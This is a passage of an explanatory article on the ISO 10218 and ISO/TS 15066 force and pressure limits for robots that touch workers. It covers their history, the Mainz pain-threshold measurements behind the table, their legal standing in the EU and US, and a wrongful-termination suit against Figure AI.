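# Force and pressure limits for robot contact with people: ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 as numeric injury rules

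## Background: robots that may touch people, and two kinds of norm

Contact limits are numerical caps on how hard an industrial robot may strike or press on a person who works beside it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists them in two documents, ISO/TS 15066 (2016) and ISO 10218-2 (2025). Each region of the body, such as the hand or thigh, has its own limits for force, in newtons, and pressure, in newtons per square centimetre. An engineer can use an instrument to check whether a robot stays within these limits. The same documents also require the engineer to assess the risks of the whole installation and reduce them adequately, but an instrument cannot measure whether the reduction is adequate.

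### The arm and the missing fence

The robots covered here are mostly jointed arms. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration wrote for its inspectors, lists four components: the arm, the controller that drives it, a hand-held pendant for programming it, and the end-effector, which is the tool the arm carries, such as a gripper or welding torch. Arms that work beside people typically lift heavy parts, handle awkward loads or tighten screws, according to EU-OSHA, the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work. Most of them share a space with people but do not yet work with them on the same task. In a 2024 European survey that EU-OSHA cites, 10% of respondents in industry reported using robots of this kind at their workplace.

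Traditionally, robot arms worked behind fences. According to the introduction to ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2016), factories kept operators out of the robot's area while the robot was active, so they often could not automate jobs that needed human intervention partway through. A fenced arm can be as fast and heavy as the work requires because nobody is within its reach.

Without a fence, the safety design has to allow for contact between the robot and a person, which would be a breach of the design in a fenced cell. Someone must work out which parts of the arm can reach which parts of the person, at what speed, and whether a wall or fixture is behind the person. The corner radius of the gripper, which hardly matters to people outside a fenced cell, also becomes important because it affects whether a bump leaves a cut.

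ISO uses the term "collaborative application" for an installation in which people and a moving robot share a space. The industry still says "collaborative robots" or "cobots", but ISO (2025) dropped the phrase from ISO 10218-2, reasoning that only an application can be collaborative, not a robot alone. ISO illustrates this by comparing a robot that carries a small hot metal bolt with one that carries a large box of paper tissues, where the bolt is the dangerous load. OSHA similarly warns inspectors that an arm that lifts only 3 kg and looks harmless can still be part of a very dangerous application.

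### Who does what, and in which document

The manufacturer builds the arm, its controller and safety functions such as a monitored speed limit. The integrator combines the robot, tool, workpiece and surroundings into a finished installation, and ISO requires the integrator to carry out the risk assessment. An operator is anyone allowed to work in or around the installation, including the people who program and repair it. OSHA points out that under US law the employer must keep the workplace safe whatever the integrator has done. Some employers integrate their own robots and so have both responsibilities.

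The integrator has the central role in contact limits, because the manufacturer cannot know where the arm will stand or what it will hold. OSHA asks for a separate risk assessment of each installation, even when two in the same plant use identical equipment, since one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway. The arm might pin someone against the wall, while the same movement next to the walkway might only knock them back a step.

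Four documents divide up the subject:

- ISO 12100 covers machinery of every kind. It sets out risk assessment as a documented process: identify the hazards, estimate and evaluate the risk of each, and decide whether to reduce it.
- ISO 10218-1 covers the robot as it leaves the manufacturer. ISO (2025) classes the robot at this stage as "partly completed machinery", since it has no tool or task yet.
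- ISO 10218-2 covers the finished installation, and its 2025 edition carries the contact limits in an annex.
- ISO/TS 15066 is a technical specification from 2016 that supplemented the earlier editions of both parts of ISO 10218. It lists contact limits as well, and ISO has since moved most of its requirements into ISO 10218-2.

ISO 12100 is the parent of the other three documents, but the more specific document takes priority. Where a provision of ISO 10218-2 differs from one in ISO 12100, the ISO 10218-2 provision applies to machines designed and built to that standard.

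These standards apply to workplaces where the public is absent or kept away. Their contact limits are meant for working adults, and the scope of ISO 10218-2 excludes medical robots, household products and service robots that members of the public can approach. The limits therefore can't be used to decide how hard a robot may bump a child or a hospital patient.

### Ways of sharing a space

ISO/TS 15066 lists four ways in which a person and a powered robot can work in the same space:

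- Monitored standstill: the arm stops when a person enters and holds still, with its power on, until the person has left.
- Hand-guided control: the arm moves only while a person steers it by hand.
- Speed and separation monitoring: sensors track the person, and the arm slows or stops before the two can meet.
- Power and force limiting (PFL): the arm may keep moving and may touch the person, provided that the force and pressure of the contact stay within limits.

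ISO 10218-2 keeps the last three as ways of collaborating and treats monitored standstill as a safety function that can support them.

Only PFL relies on contact being tolerable. OSHA describes contact in this mode as "expected and permitted" and explains two ways to make it tolerable. A manufacturer can build an arm so light, slow or weak that it lacks the energy to do harm, or can fit the arm with sensors, such as torque sensors at every joint, and a safety controller that slows or stops it when the readings show resistance.

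EU-OSHA notes that the second method mostly needs a contact to trigger the stop. The sensors therefore cannot prevent the first blow, and its severity depends on how fast the arm was moving, how much mass was behind it and what shape it had. For this reason, PFL installations usually run at much lower speeds and with much lighter loads than their robots could manage. Many integrators also combine PFL with speed and separation monitoring, so that the arm runs fast while nobody is near and slows to a tolerable speed when somebody approaches.

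Contact between a robot and a person can be transient or quasi-static. In a transient contact, the robot hits a body part that is free to recoil, and the impact is over quickly. In a quasi-static contact, the robot traps the body part against something, such as a fixture or another part of the machine, and presses on it for some time. Each type has its own limits for each region of the body. For the most sensitive regions, including the face, temples and throat, OSHA advises designers to prevent any contact with the robot.

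### Force, pressure and peak pressure

Force is the total push, measured in newtons (N). Holding up a 100-gram apple takes about one newton. Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on, measured here in newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²).

Suppose someone presses an open palm against your upper arm with 50 N, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag of potatoes. If the palm touches the arm over 50 cm², the pressure is 1 N/cm², and you feel a firm push. If they press instead with the tip of a flat screwdriver, 6 mm wide and 1 mm thick, a force gauge would still read 50 N, but the contact area shrinks to 0.06 cm². The pressure rises to more than 800 N/cm², and the screwdriver may well break the skin.

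Average pressure can also be misleading. Suppose the pushing hand has a ring on it, and 10 of the 50 newtons pass through 0.2 cm² of metal. The average over the whole palm is still 1 N/cm², but the pressure on the skin under the ring is 50 N/cm². Peak pressure is the highest pressure at any point of the contact surface, and here it is fifty times the average.

Listing both force and pressure limits covers dangerous contacts that either limit alone would allow. A screwdriver can press on a person with high pressure but too little force to exceed a force limit. With only a pressure limit, a wide, well-padded arm could squeeze a person's chest very hard against a wall before the pressure at any one point became alarming.

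### Numeric rules and open-ended standards

Road law uses two kinds of norm. "Do not exceed 50 km/h" is a numeric rule, which lawyers also call a bright-line rule. A measurable value fixes in advance what counts as a breach, and anyone with a speedometer can apply it. "Drive with reasonable care" is an open-ended standard. What it requires depends on the rain, the traffic and the children on the pavement, so somebody has to judge each case. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a standard gets its content afterwards. A limit on robot contact is a numeric rule, like the speed limit, while the duty to reduce risk adequately is an open-ended standard.

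Engineers call ISO 10218-2 a standard because it is a published technical document, but it contains numeric rules, which lawyers contrast with standards. From here on, "ISO standard" means the document and "open-ended standard" means the kind of norm.

Even a firmly worded rule leaves some cases unsettled. Hart (1961), in *The Concept of Law*, gives the example of a rule that bars vehicles from a park. A motor car is plainly a vehicle, but the word alone does not settle whether a bicycle, an aeroplane or a pair of roller skates is one, so whoever applies the rule has to choose. Hart calls this property of general terms open texture. He traces the need for such choices to two human handicaps. Rule-makers do not know every combination of facts that the future will bring, and for that reason their aims are not fully settled either. ISO faces the first handicap too, and concedes in ISO 10218-2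 that it cannot list every significant hazard, because robot applications vary too much.

Hart also argues that when cases vary too widely for a legislature to usefully frame uniform rules in advance, it can state a duty in general terms and leave a specialised body to specify what the duty means for each industry. One of his examples is a duty on industry to provide "safe systems of work". The contact limits similarly specify what a general safety duty means for one small part of machine safety, although the body that wrote them is not a public authority.

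A numeric contact limit still depends on words with open texture, even though a reading either exceeds the limit or does not. Each limit applies to a particular body part, such as a hand or a thigh, and to a contact that either traps that part or lets it recoil. These are ordinary words with borderline cases. If the arm pushes someone's elbow into a stack of half-empty cartons, the elbow can move back, but less and less. A person has to decide whether the robot has trapped it before anyone can look up the right number.

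A rule can also give the wrong result when its wording is clear. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) revisits an objection that the legal philosopher Lon Fuller made to Hart in 1958. Suppose some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but keeping it out would do nothing for peace and quiet. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without asking what it is for. In his earlier book *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer accepts that the words can bind even where they fail to serve the rule's purpose, and he treats such failures as a normal feature of rules.

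A rule is over-inclusive when it forbids something that causes none of the harm it is meant to prevent, as the 50 km/h limit does for a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road at dawn. It is under-inclusive when it permits something that does cause that harm, such as driving past a school at 50 in thick fog. Contact limits could fail either way, by forbidding a bump that would hurt nobody or by allowing one that injures someone.

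We can't say which of these happens, or how often, without knowing what the limits are meant to prevent, and OSHA gives two answers. In one passage, it says force and pressure are limited so that the worker is not injured. In another, it says they are limited to avoid pain. These aims differ because a contact can hurt without injuring anyone, and it is at least an open question whether a contact can injure someone before it hurts. This leaves the question of what can be settled about injury with a limit in newtons, and what still requires judgement.

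## How the limits entered the ISO standards, and their legal force

In 2006, ISO set a few numeric limits for the whole robot. It dropped them in 2011, and in 2016 it published a much longer list of contact limits, with separate values for each region of the human body. That list is now in an annex to ISO 10218-2 that ISO classes as guidance, so a robot can exceed a limit without automatically breaching the standard or the law.

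### One set of figures for every robot

In ISO's *Robots for industrial environments* (2006), the first edition of ISO 10218-1, "collaborating robot criteria" appear among the new requirements, with a clause of their own, 5.10. A robot could work alongside people if it met any one of three conditions, measured at the flange (the plate that holds the tool) or at the tool's working point:

- a speed of at most 0.25 m/s
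- a dynamic power of at most 80 W
- a static force of at most 150 N

These figures were alternatives, although later writers often quote them as if a robot had to meet all of them, and they did not offer the same protection. Power is force multiplied by speed, so 80 W allows 320 N at 0.25 m/s but only 80 N at 1 m/s. The speed condition did not limit force, so an arm moving at 0.2 m/s would meet it and could still crush a hand against a fixture, although the manufacturer had to assess that hazard separately.

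ISO applied the figures to the robot itself because Part 2, which covers finished installations, was still in preparation. ISO acknowledged in the introduction to Part 1 that the risks vary with how a robot is installed and used, but a figure for the arm alone cannot reflect that.

Sami Haddadin, a roboticist at the German Aerospace Center whose group studied robot impacts with crash-test equipment, objected in 2007 that the conditions were too restrictive and did not distinguish enough between cases. They held robots to a fraction of their possible performance, which his group's impact results did not seem to justify. By 2014 the criticism was that the limits were often too conservative but in some situations not conservative enough, leaving a risk of serious injury. This can easily happen when one number has to cover contacts as different as a padded forearm nudging a thigh and a bare gripper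 striking a throat.

### Judgement in 2011, and a German table to fill the gap

In the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, clause 5.10 of Part 1 required a robot designed for collaborative operation to comply with one or more of the four ways of sharing a space described earlier, according to EWI's *Understanding Collaborative Robot Safety* (2018). For power and force limiting, ISO removed the 150 N and 80 W figures and left the values to the risk assessment.

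This dealt with Haddadin's objection to a single number, since an integrator could now take account of the gripper, the wall and the part of the body at risk. But integrators had no values to look up, so two competent firms could assess the same cell and settle on quite different forces. An inspector would have had little basis for choosing between them.

The German statutory accident insurers pay for workplace injuries, so they have a direct interest in preventing them. In DGUV's *Occupational safety at workplaces involving collaborative robots* (2010), their research institute complained that the newly developed standards held "no satisfactory criteria or values" for limiting the consequences of a collision. The institute, then called BGIA and now IFA, had already published its own limits as recommendations (BGIA, 2009), which it revised in February 2011. It divided the body into 15 regions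 and gave each a limit for clamping force, impact force and pressure, drawing on injury literature and on existing limits for powered doors and gates.

BGIA's values illustrate Haddadin's point. The 2006 static limit of 150 N is higher than the clamping force BGIA accepted for nine of the 15 body regions, including the hand (135 N), the face (65 N) and the front of the neck (35 N). It is lower than the force BGIA accepted for five others, such as the thigh (220 N), and equal to it for the upper arm. If BGIA was roughly right, the 2006 limit was too lenient for most regions and needlessly strict for most of the others.

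BGIA also showed how its force and pressure limits combine. In a worked example for the hand, it took 135 N as the maximum force and assumed a maximum pressure of 50 N/cm². A force of 135 N produces that pressure over a contact area of 2.7 cm². The robot must press with less force if the area is smaller, but it may not exceed 135 N on a larger area, even if the pressure stays below 50 N/cm².

This was a clear move back towards numbers, but BGIA called them "orientation values" that later research might change. It also required that there be no sharp or cutting edges where a collision could happen, that contact surfaces be at least 5 mm across, and that a works doctor decide whether a person was fit for the job. BGIA considered workers protected only if the integrator met all of these as well as ISO 10218. It was prepared to tolerate injuries of at most level 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale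 (AIS), which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (most severe), and it ruled out fractures and bleeding wounds.

### Into ISO, as a technical specification

ISO took up the German approach in ISO/TS 15066 in 2016. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes how the BGIA recommendations led to the technical specification and then to ISO 10218-2. It gives two possible criteria for tolerable contact, the point where pressure becomes painful and the point where a minor injury such as swelling or a small bruise begins. Research on pain thresholds, which BGIA did not have in 2009, supplied many of the later values.

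With the 2016 document, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, the ISO texts moved back towards numbers, but in about the weakest form available. The document is a technical specification, which ranks below a full ISO standard. ISO uses technical specifications where the technology is still developing or its members are not ready to agree on a standard. In a note on the values, part of the introduction reproduced by the Italian publisher Certifico, ISO calls collaborative operation "a developing field". The contents list places the clause on power and force limiting, 5.5.5, in the main text, but the limits themselves are in Annex A, which ISO labelled informative, so for nine years the numbers that engineers used were guidance attached to a supplement.

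### Annexes M and N in the 2025 edition

The 2025 edition ended the supplementary status by placing the limits in a full ISO standard, but they did not become requirements in the process. The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) shows how ISO divided the material:

| Part of ISO 10218-2:2025 | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 4.3.2 | Risk assessment for contacts between moving parts and operators | Main text |
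| Clause 5.14.6 | Power and force limiting | Main text |
| Clause 6.3.3 | Verification and validation of biomechanical limits | Main text |
| Annex L | Separation distance for speed and separation monitoring | Normative |
| Annex M | Limits for quasi-static and transient contact | Informative |
| Annex N | Validation of power and force limiting applications | Informative |

"Normative" text contains what a firm has to do to claim that it follows the ISO standard, and "informative" text helps the firm do it. The three clauses require the integrator to assess possible contacts, design the power and force limiting, and check the result against biomechanical limits. Most of the detail that an engineer would use in practice, though, is in the informative annexes. Clause 6.3.3 takes up part of a single page, whereas Annex M runs to 11 pages and Annex N to 17.

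ISO made Annex L normative, so it was willing to make an annex on a measurable quantity binding in the same document. It doesn't explain in the contents list why it treated the contact limits differently. The most likely reason is that stopping distances can be calculated from speeds and reaction times, whereas tolerable forces depend on human bodies and on research that is still changing the values.

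### How bright is a line in an informative annex?

Because Annex M is informative, an integrator whose gripper can press on a worker's forearm with 20% more force than the annex lists can still argue that a higher limit is justified. If the annex were normative, the installation would not conform. The integrator must satisfy the main text and needs evidence for the higher limit, perhaps from injury research on that part of the arm. Few firms have such evidence or would want to pay for it, so I expect most to slow the robot down until the measured force is within the annex's limit.

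The annex therefore works as a default, as is common elsewhere in the 2025 edition. Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee, describes an explicit case in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The 2011 edition required much the same reliability from nearly every safety function in the robot's control system. The 2025 edition sets a default reliability level for each function, which a designer can adopt or replace after a more comprehensive risk assessment, with more paperwork. In *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, the German occupational safety body KAN also points to "a new approach to risk assessment" in the revision.

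Assessors also have to use judgement before they read a value from the annex. EU-OSHA describes the allowable force and pressure as values that a risk assessment of the specific workplace determines and verifies. On that description, the table is a starting point, and the assessor remains responsible for the number. The 2025 edition thus made the numeric limits more prominent but left the final decision to the assessor's judgement.

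### What the limits do in EU law

Annex I of the EU Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, sets out essential health and safety requirements in open-ended terms. They cover hazards such as moving parts, sharp edges and trapping, but set no force limits for body parts such as the hand or thigh. A manufacturer must meet these requirements, and an integrator who assembles a finished robot cell generally counts as its manufacturer.

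Harmonised standards provide the technical detail for these broad duties. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to draft them, checks the result and publishes a reference to each one in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, a machine built to the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must accept that it meets the essential requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer who uses another solution has to demonstrate, without this presumption, that it is safe enough.

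Both parts of the 2025 edition now have this status. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), adopted on 4 September 2026 and published three days later, lists them without restriction. ISO had published the texts in February 2025, so the presumption came 19 months after the limits. IBF Solutions reports that an unresolved copyright question had put the listing in doubt. In the Malamud case, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public interest justified free access to harmonised standards, which standards bodies sell to finance part of their work.

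In the European edition of ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the presumption applies only to compliance with the "normative clauses" of ISO 10218-2 listed in Annex ZA, which matches them to the Directive's requirements. The annex lists clause 5.14, which includes power and force limiting, against the risks of moving parts, and clause 6, on verification, against the general principles of safe design. It omits clause 4, on risk assessment, and Annexes M and N.

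The absence of annexes from the table is limited evidence on its own, since the table also omits Annexes C and L, which are normative. For Part 1, the table in the European edition of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) does name two annexes. The word "normative" matters more, because it excludes informative annexes whether or not the table names them. So an integrator neither gains the presumption just by keeping every reading below the Annex M values nor loses it just by exceeding one. The presumption depends on whether the installation complies with clauses 5 and 6, and the readings are evidence of that.

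*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a research survey, describes limits of this kind as "quantifiable and enforceable metrics". Annex M shows that they are quantifiable, but "enforceable" is too strong, because an authority can enforce only the essential requirement. The authority may well use the number to argue that a manufacturer has failed to meet that requirement, and a manufacturer without a better argument will probably lose.

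The present arrangement will also end soon. On 20 January 2027, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Directive, and the Commission's September decision repeals the entire list of standards harmonised under the Directive. The 2025 edition will therefore be on the old list for about four and a half months. The Commission did not remove the 2011 edition, so during that time a manufacturer can apparently claim the presumption from either edition, although only the 2025 edition has a table of contact limits.

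According to a European Commission draft request to the standards bodies, Article 20(1) of the Regulation still gives the same presumption to products that conform to harmonised standards listed in the Official Journal. But the standards must be listed in support of the Regulation, and Annex ZA of the 2025 edition refers only to the Directive. The Commission began the changeover with its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), which covers both new harmonised standards and older ones that need revision. Unless the Commission lists ISO 10218-2 under the Regulation, following the standard after 20 January will still be good evidence of careful engineering but will no longer give the presumption.

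### What they do in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the presumption. A trade body, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), adapts ISO 10218 as an American national standard, currently ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the previous edition also became an American national standard, and Canada adopted it as CSA Z434. These are consensus standards, agreed on by committees of manufacturers, users and other interested parties, and they are voluntary unless a legislature or agency writes them into law.

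OSHA has not done so for robots and has no regulation specific to them. It can rely on its general machinery rules and on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation of the clause, OSHA has to show that a hazard existed, that the employer or the industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. A consensus standard can be evidence that the industry recognised the hazard and had a feasible way to reduce it.

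The table is much less useful for showing that the harm is serious. A limit based on the onset of pain is well below what most people would call serious physical harm. An employer whose robot exceeds such a limit by a few newtons has ignored the industry's advice, but OSHA would need other evidence, such as the shape of the tool or a history of injuries, to show that someone was likely to be badly hurt. The statute's threshold for serious harm lies somewhere between a few newtons over the limit and ten times the limit, but the table does not show where.

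The documents play a similar role in private lawsuits. Workers' compensation usually prevents injured employees from suing their own employer for negligence, so they tend to sue the robot's manufacturer or the integrator instead. Courts commonly allow consensus standards as evidence of what a reasonably careful firm would have done, although the rules differ between states and types of claim. Exceeding a limit may suggest carelessness, but the injured person must still show that it caused the injury. A firm that complied with the standard may still be held liable. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radio receivers, even though few tugs had them, because a whole industry can lag behind what prudence requires.

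### The suit against Figure AI

A pending American lawsuit involves the contact limits, though it is not over an injury. Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company for wrongful termination in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports his lawyer's assertion that Figure dismissed him in September, days after he warned its chief executive and chief engineer about the danger of its robots. Figure has said that it dismissed him for poor performance and has called the allegations false.

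Gruendel alleges that he ran impact tests on Figure's F.02 robot in 2025. Futurism quotes his claim that the impacts measured "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", and Pascal's blog summary of the complaint connects that threshold to ISO/TS 15066. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door next to an employee, and that the company cancelled work to certify an emergency stop. The law firm DDG adds the allegation that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents and near misses. No court has tested these allegations.

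In these allegations, the limits help Gruendel show that his warnings were serious and rested on a measure the industry recognises. He does not need to prove that exceeding them was illegal. The court could decide why Figure dismissed him without ruling on how much force a robot may lawfully exert on a person.

It is also uncertain how much of ISO 10218-2 would apply to such a machine. Futurism reports that F.02 robots worked for 11 months on a BMW assembly line, the kind of workplace the standard is meant for, but the standard excludes hazards from a robot's own mobility. At most, the limits could apply to a blow from the robot's arm in a factory, but not to the robot falling on someone.

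Gruendel's most serious allegation does not depend on the limits. He estimated that the robot could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. A judge could not tell from a multiple of the pain threshold alone what would happen to the person, so Gruendel had to compare the robot's force with the force that causes a fracture.

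## The limit table and the studies behind it

The contact limits come from separate pieces of research that used different definitions of harm. A medical team in Mainz pressed on volunteers until they felt pain, and its measurements became the pressure limits. The force limits are older and come from a review of published research. They mark the point where slight injuries begin. The table also includes a factor, based on two papers, that raises both limits for brief contact.

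### The table

ISO charges for its documents, but the German accident insurers' association, DGUV, prints the whole table in *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guidance sheet for firms that build or inspect power and force limiting installations. According to the sheet, ISO adopted these values in ISO/TS 15066.

The table covers 29 points on the body and sorts them into 12 regions. Each point has its own limit for peak pressure, while all the points in a region share one force limit. These ten points give an idea of the range:

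| Body point | Region | Peak pressure limit (N/cm²) | Force limit (N) | Factor for a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of forehead | Skull and forehead | 130 | 130 | none |
| Jaw muscle | Face | 110 | 65 | none |
| Neck muscle | Neck | 140 | 150 | 2 |
| Breastbone | Chest | 120 | 140 | 2 |
| Abdominal muscle | Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 2 |
| Forearm muscle | Lower arm and wrist | 180 | 160 | 2 |
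| Forefinger pad, dominant hand | Hand and fingers | 300 | 140 | 2 |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | Hand and fingers | 190 | 140 | 2 |
| Thigh muscle | Thigh and knee | 250 | 220 | 2 |
| Middle of shin | Lower leg | 220 | 130 | 2 |

The pressure and force columns apply when the robot traps a body part and keeps pressing. For a brief impact, the integrator multiplies both limits by the factor in the last column, which raises them to 240 N/cm² and 280 N for the breastbone.

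An installation fails if it exceeds either limit. DGUV also wants the force limit to keep the robot from knocking anyone over.

### How the Mainz team measured pain

DGUV's *Pain threshold map of the human body*, a summary of preparatory work that ended in 2011, says pain is worth measuring because it generally begins close to the load at which injury begins. Pain is also easier to study than injury, since a volunteer can report it and stop the test before being harmed.

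A literature survey by the University Medical Center in Mainz had found no systematic, standardised measurements of how much pressure on the body causes pain, so DGUV paid the centre to make them. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) describes tests on 100 healthy volunteers, 57 men and 43 women aged 18 to 66, of whom 40 worked in the metal industry. The team excluded people with conditions such as diabetes or a tendency to bleed, and anyone taking painkillers. They did not test the eyes and larynx because pressing on them is dangerous, women's breasts because they are especially sensitive, or the feet because workers wear safety shoes.

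Each volunteer sat or stood in supports that held the body part still. A machine called an algometer then pressed a plunger against the skin at a right angle. The force rose steadily, by 5 N per second at most points and by 2 N per second at the temple, jaw muscle and neck muscle. Volunteers were told to press a button when the pressure turned into barely noticeable pain, and the plunger then withdrew. The machine tested every point three times, for a total of 87 presses for each man and 84 for each woman, usually over two days.

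The plunger was square with strongly rounded edges, and DGUV's *Pain threshold map* gives its base as 14 by 14 mm. The team had first tried a round plunger with a loose pressure-sensitive film under it, but the film wrinkled. Volunteers felt the creases as sharp points and reported pain too early. The square plunger had a glued-on film with 184 sensor cells of about 1 mm² each.

This film could not cover the plunger's corners, where much of the force went, especially over soft tissue. The team therefore had to estimate the peak pressures there:

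1. It smoothed the readings and corrected those on the curved edges for sideways friction.
2. It extended the trend of the neighbouring cells into each corner.
3. It multiplied each pressure by its area and added up the results, which gave a total force.
4. It scaled all the pressures so that this total matched the force on the algometer, and took the highest one as the peak.

As a result, the peak pressures are less reliable than the forces. When the team retested 20 volunteers about a week later with a different examiner, real differences between people accounted for 95% of the variation in the forces, averaged over all the body points. For the peak pressures the share was 82%, and at the thigh muscle only 19%. Muttray and colleagues consider the pressures good enough for setting limits for a group, but not for assessing an individual. The journal article on the study, *Pressure pain thresholds*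 by Geissler, Letzel and colleagues, advises caution with the peak pressures at the spine, breastbone, forehead and abdomen, where repeated readings from the same person differed more.

Pain thresholds varied widely among the volunteers. At the jaw muscle, the most sensitive tenth signalled pain at a peak pressure of 34 N/cm² or less, while the least sensitive tenth did not signal pain until at least 182 N/cm². Women's force thresholds were about a quarter lower than men's. Metalworkers tended to have higher thresholds than the other volunteers, and age made little difference. Very anxious people probably did not sign up, but Muttray and colleagues doubt that this matters, since they expect people who work with robots to be less anxious about a slight squeeze too.

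The plunger rarely left a mark worse than redness. In 12,047 presses, the team recorded 12 small grazes, and 16 bruises on ten people. None appeared after a single press at a spot, so the team attributed them to repeated loading. It concluded that pain thresholds are probably a safe limit for clamping healthy people, but warned against applying this conclusion to people who are ill.

There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. In ten of the 16 cases, every recorded press at the bruised spot was below the pressure limit that ISO later adopted for that part of the body, so repeated contacts within the limits can evidently leave a bruise. The conclusion also concerns loads up to each person's own pain threshold, and the limits in the table are higher than that for most people.

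### Three quarters of the volunteers felt pain below the limit

DGUV states in a note to the table that the pressure limits correspond to the third quartile of the Mainz results. This means that about 75 of the 100 volunteers had signalled pain by the time the pressure reached the limit.

Rounding the third quartiles of the pain thresholds in the Mainz data to the nearest 10 N/cm² reproduces the pressure limit at all 29 points. At the back of the non-dominant hand, for example, the third quartile was 193 N/cm² and the limit is 190 N/cm². The median volunteer felt pain there at 141 N/cm². At the thigh muscle, the limit of 250 N/cm² is twice the median.

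If a robot clamps people like the Mainz volunteers exactly at the pressure limit, it will exceed the pain thresholds of about three in four of them, and probably of a larger share of the women. For the most sensitive tenth, the limit at the jaw muscle is more than three times the pressure at which pain began. The Mainz tests can't show how much that would hurt, because every press was meant to end at the first sign of pain. It is therefore misleading to describe the limits as a ban on causing pain. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) does this when it states that under ISO/TS 15066 a collision may not exceed a person's pain threshold.

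Measurement error probably raised the limits a little further. Random error spreads out the measured thresholds, which raises the third quartile. At the thigh muscle, where different examiners' readings agreed least, a rough calculation from the team's repeatability figures gives an increase of 12% to 17%.

Muttray and colleagues deliberately left the choice of cut-off to the ISO committee, which chose the third quartile. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) attributes the specific pressure values to the distribution of the data, but gives no reason for choosing them. The Mainz report contains some considerations that could have counted in favour of a high value: metalworkers seemed less sensitive than other people, nobody bruised on the first press, and clamping is supposed to be a rare mishap that the firm then investigates.

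The committee may also have considered practicality. A limit that spared nine out of ten volunteers any pain would have been 74 N/cm² for the back of the non-dominant hand, instead of 190 N/cm², and many ordinary grippers would have had trouble meeting it. Either way, the committee had to make a value judgement about how much pain is acceptable, because that could not be determined from the measurements.

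The table has separate limits for the dominant and non-dominant hand at four points, although the team had advised the committee to base the limits on the non-dominant side of the body. The end joint of the forefinger, for example, has a limit of 280 N/cm² on the dominant hand and 220 N/cm² on the other. An integrator can hardly use this distinction, because the robot has no information about which hand it has caught or whether the person is left-handed, as 11 of the volunteers were.

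The new pressure limits were also much higher than the ones they replaced. BGIA had allowed 60 N/cm² on the hand, where the table now allows 190 to 300 N/cm², and 20 N/cm² on the face, where it now allows 110 N/cm². Across the body, the new limits are about 2.3 to 5.5 times the old ones. Finer sensors may explain some of the increase. BGIA accepted sensor cells of up to 10 mm², which average out narrow peaks that the 1 mm² cells in Mainz could pick up. Thresholds also seem to depend heavily on who measures them and how. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han and colleagues, 2022) reported averages of only 22 to 113 N/cm² in 40 men, compared with Mainz medians of 66 to 195 N/cm².

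### Where the force limits come from

DGUV attributes the force limits to a review of 180 literature sources by its research institute, IFA. The limits refer to the onset of injuries below AIS 1, the lowest level of the Abbreviated Injury Scale. DGUV considered them conservative enough based on past experience, but said further research was in preparation.

The table keeps BGIA's old clamping force limits for nine of its 12 body regions. It raises the limit for the neck from 145 N to 150 N and for the hand from 135 N to 140 N, and lowers the limit for the lower leg from 140 N to 130 N. It omits BGIA's limits for the front of the neck, the buttocks and the feet.

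BGIA tolerated injuries up to and including AIS 1, but DGUV later placed nearly the same forces below AIS 1. The difference may just be loose wording, but it leaves some doubt about which injuries a limit of 140 N on the hand should prevent. The limits are also hard to trace to the evidence, because the reference in DGUV's note leads to a German safety ordinance instead of the review, presumably by mistake.

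The force limits are not the pressure limits multiplied by a contact area of 1 cm², although some robotics papers describe them that way. That calculation would give 190 N or 200 N for the back of the hand, where the force limit is 140 N, and 220 N for the shin, where it is 130 N. The force and pressure limits for the forehead are both 130, but this is a coincidence. BGIA's recommendations already had 130 N for the forehead in February 2011, more than a year before the Mainz team began its main tests.

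The force limits are not pain thresholds either. The Mainz team recorded the force at which each volunteer felt pain from the plunger, which had a surface of about 1.9 cm². At the back of the non-dominant hand, the median was 44 N and the least sensitive volunteer averaged 119 N. The limit there is 140 N. At 24 of the 29 points, every volunteer's average was below the force limit.

This doesn't make the force limits too high, because a broad, padded robot arm spreads the load over much more skin than the plunger did.

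### Which limit the robot reaches first

The calculation in BGIA's worked example also applies to the limits in the table. On the back of the non-dominant hand, a contact with an evenly spread load reaches the force and pressure limits at the same time if its area is 0.74 cm² (140 N divided by 190 N/cm²), equal to a square with sides of about 8.6 mm.

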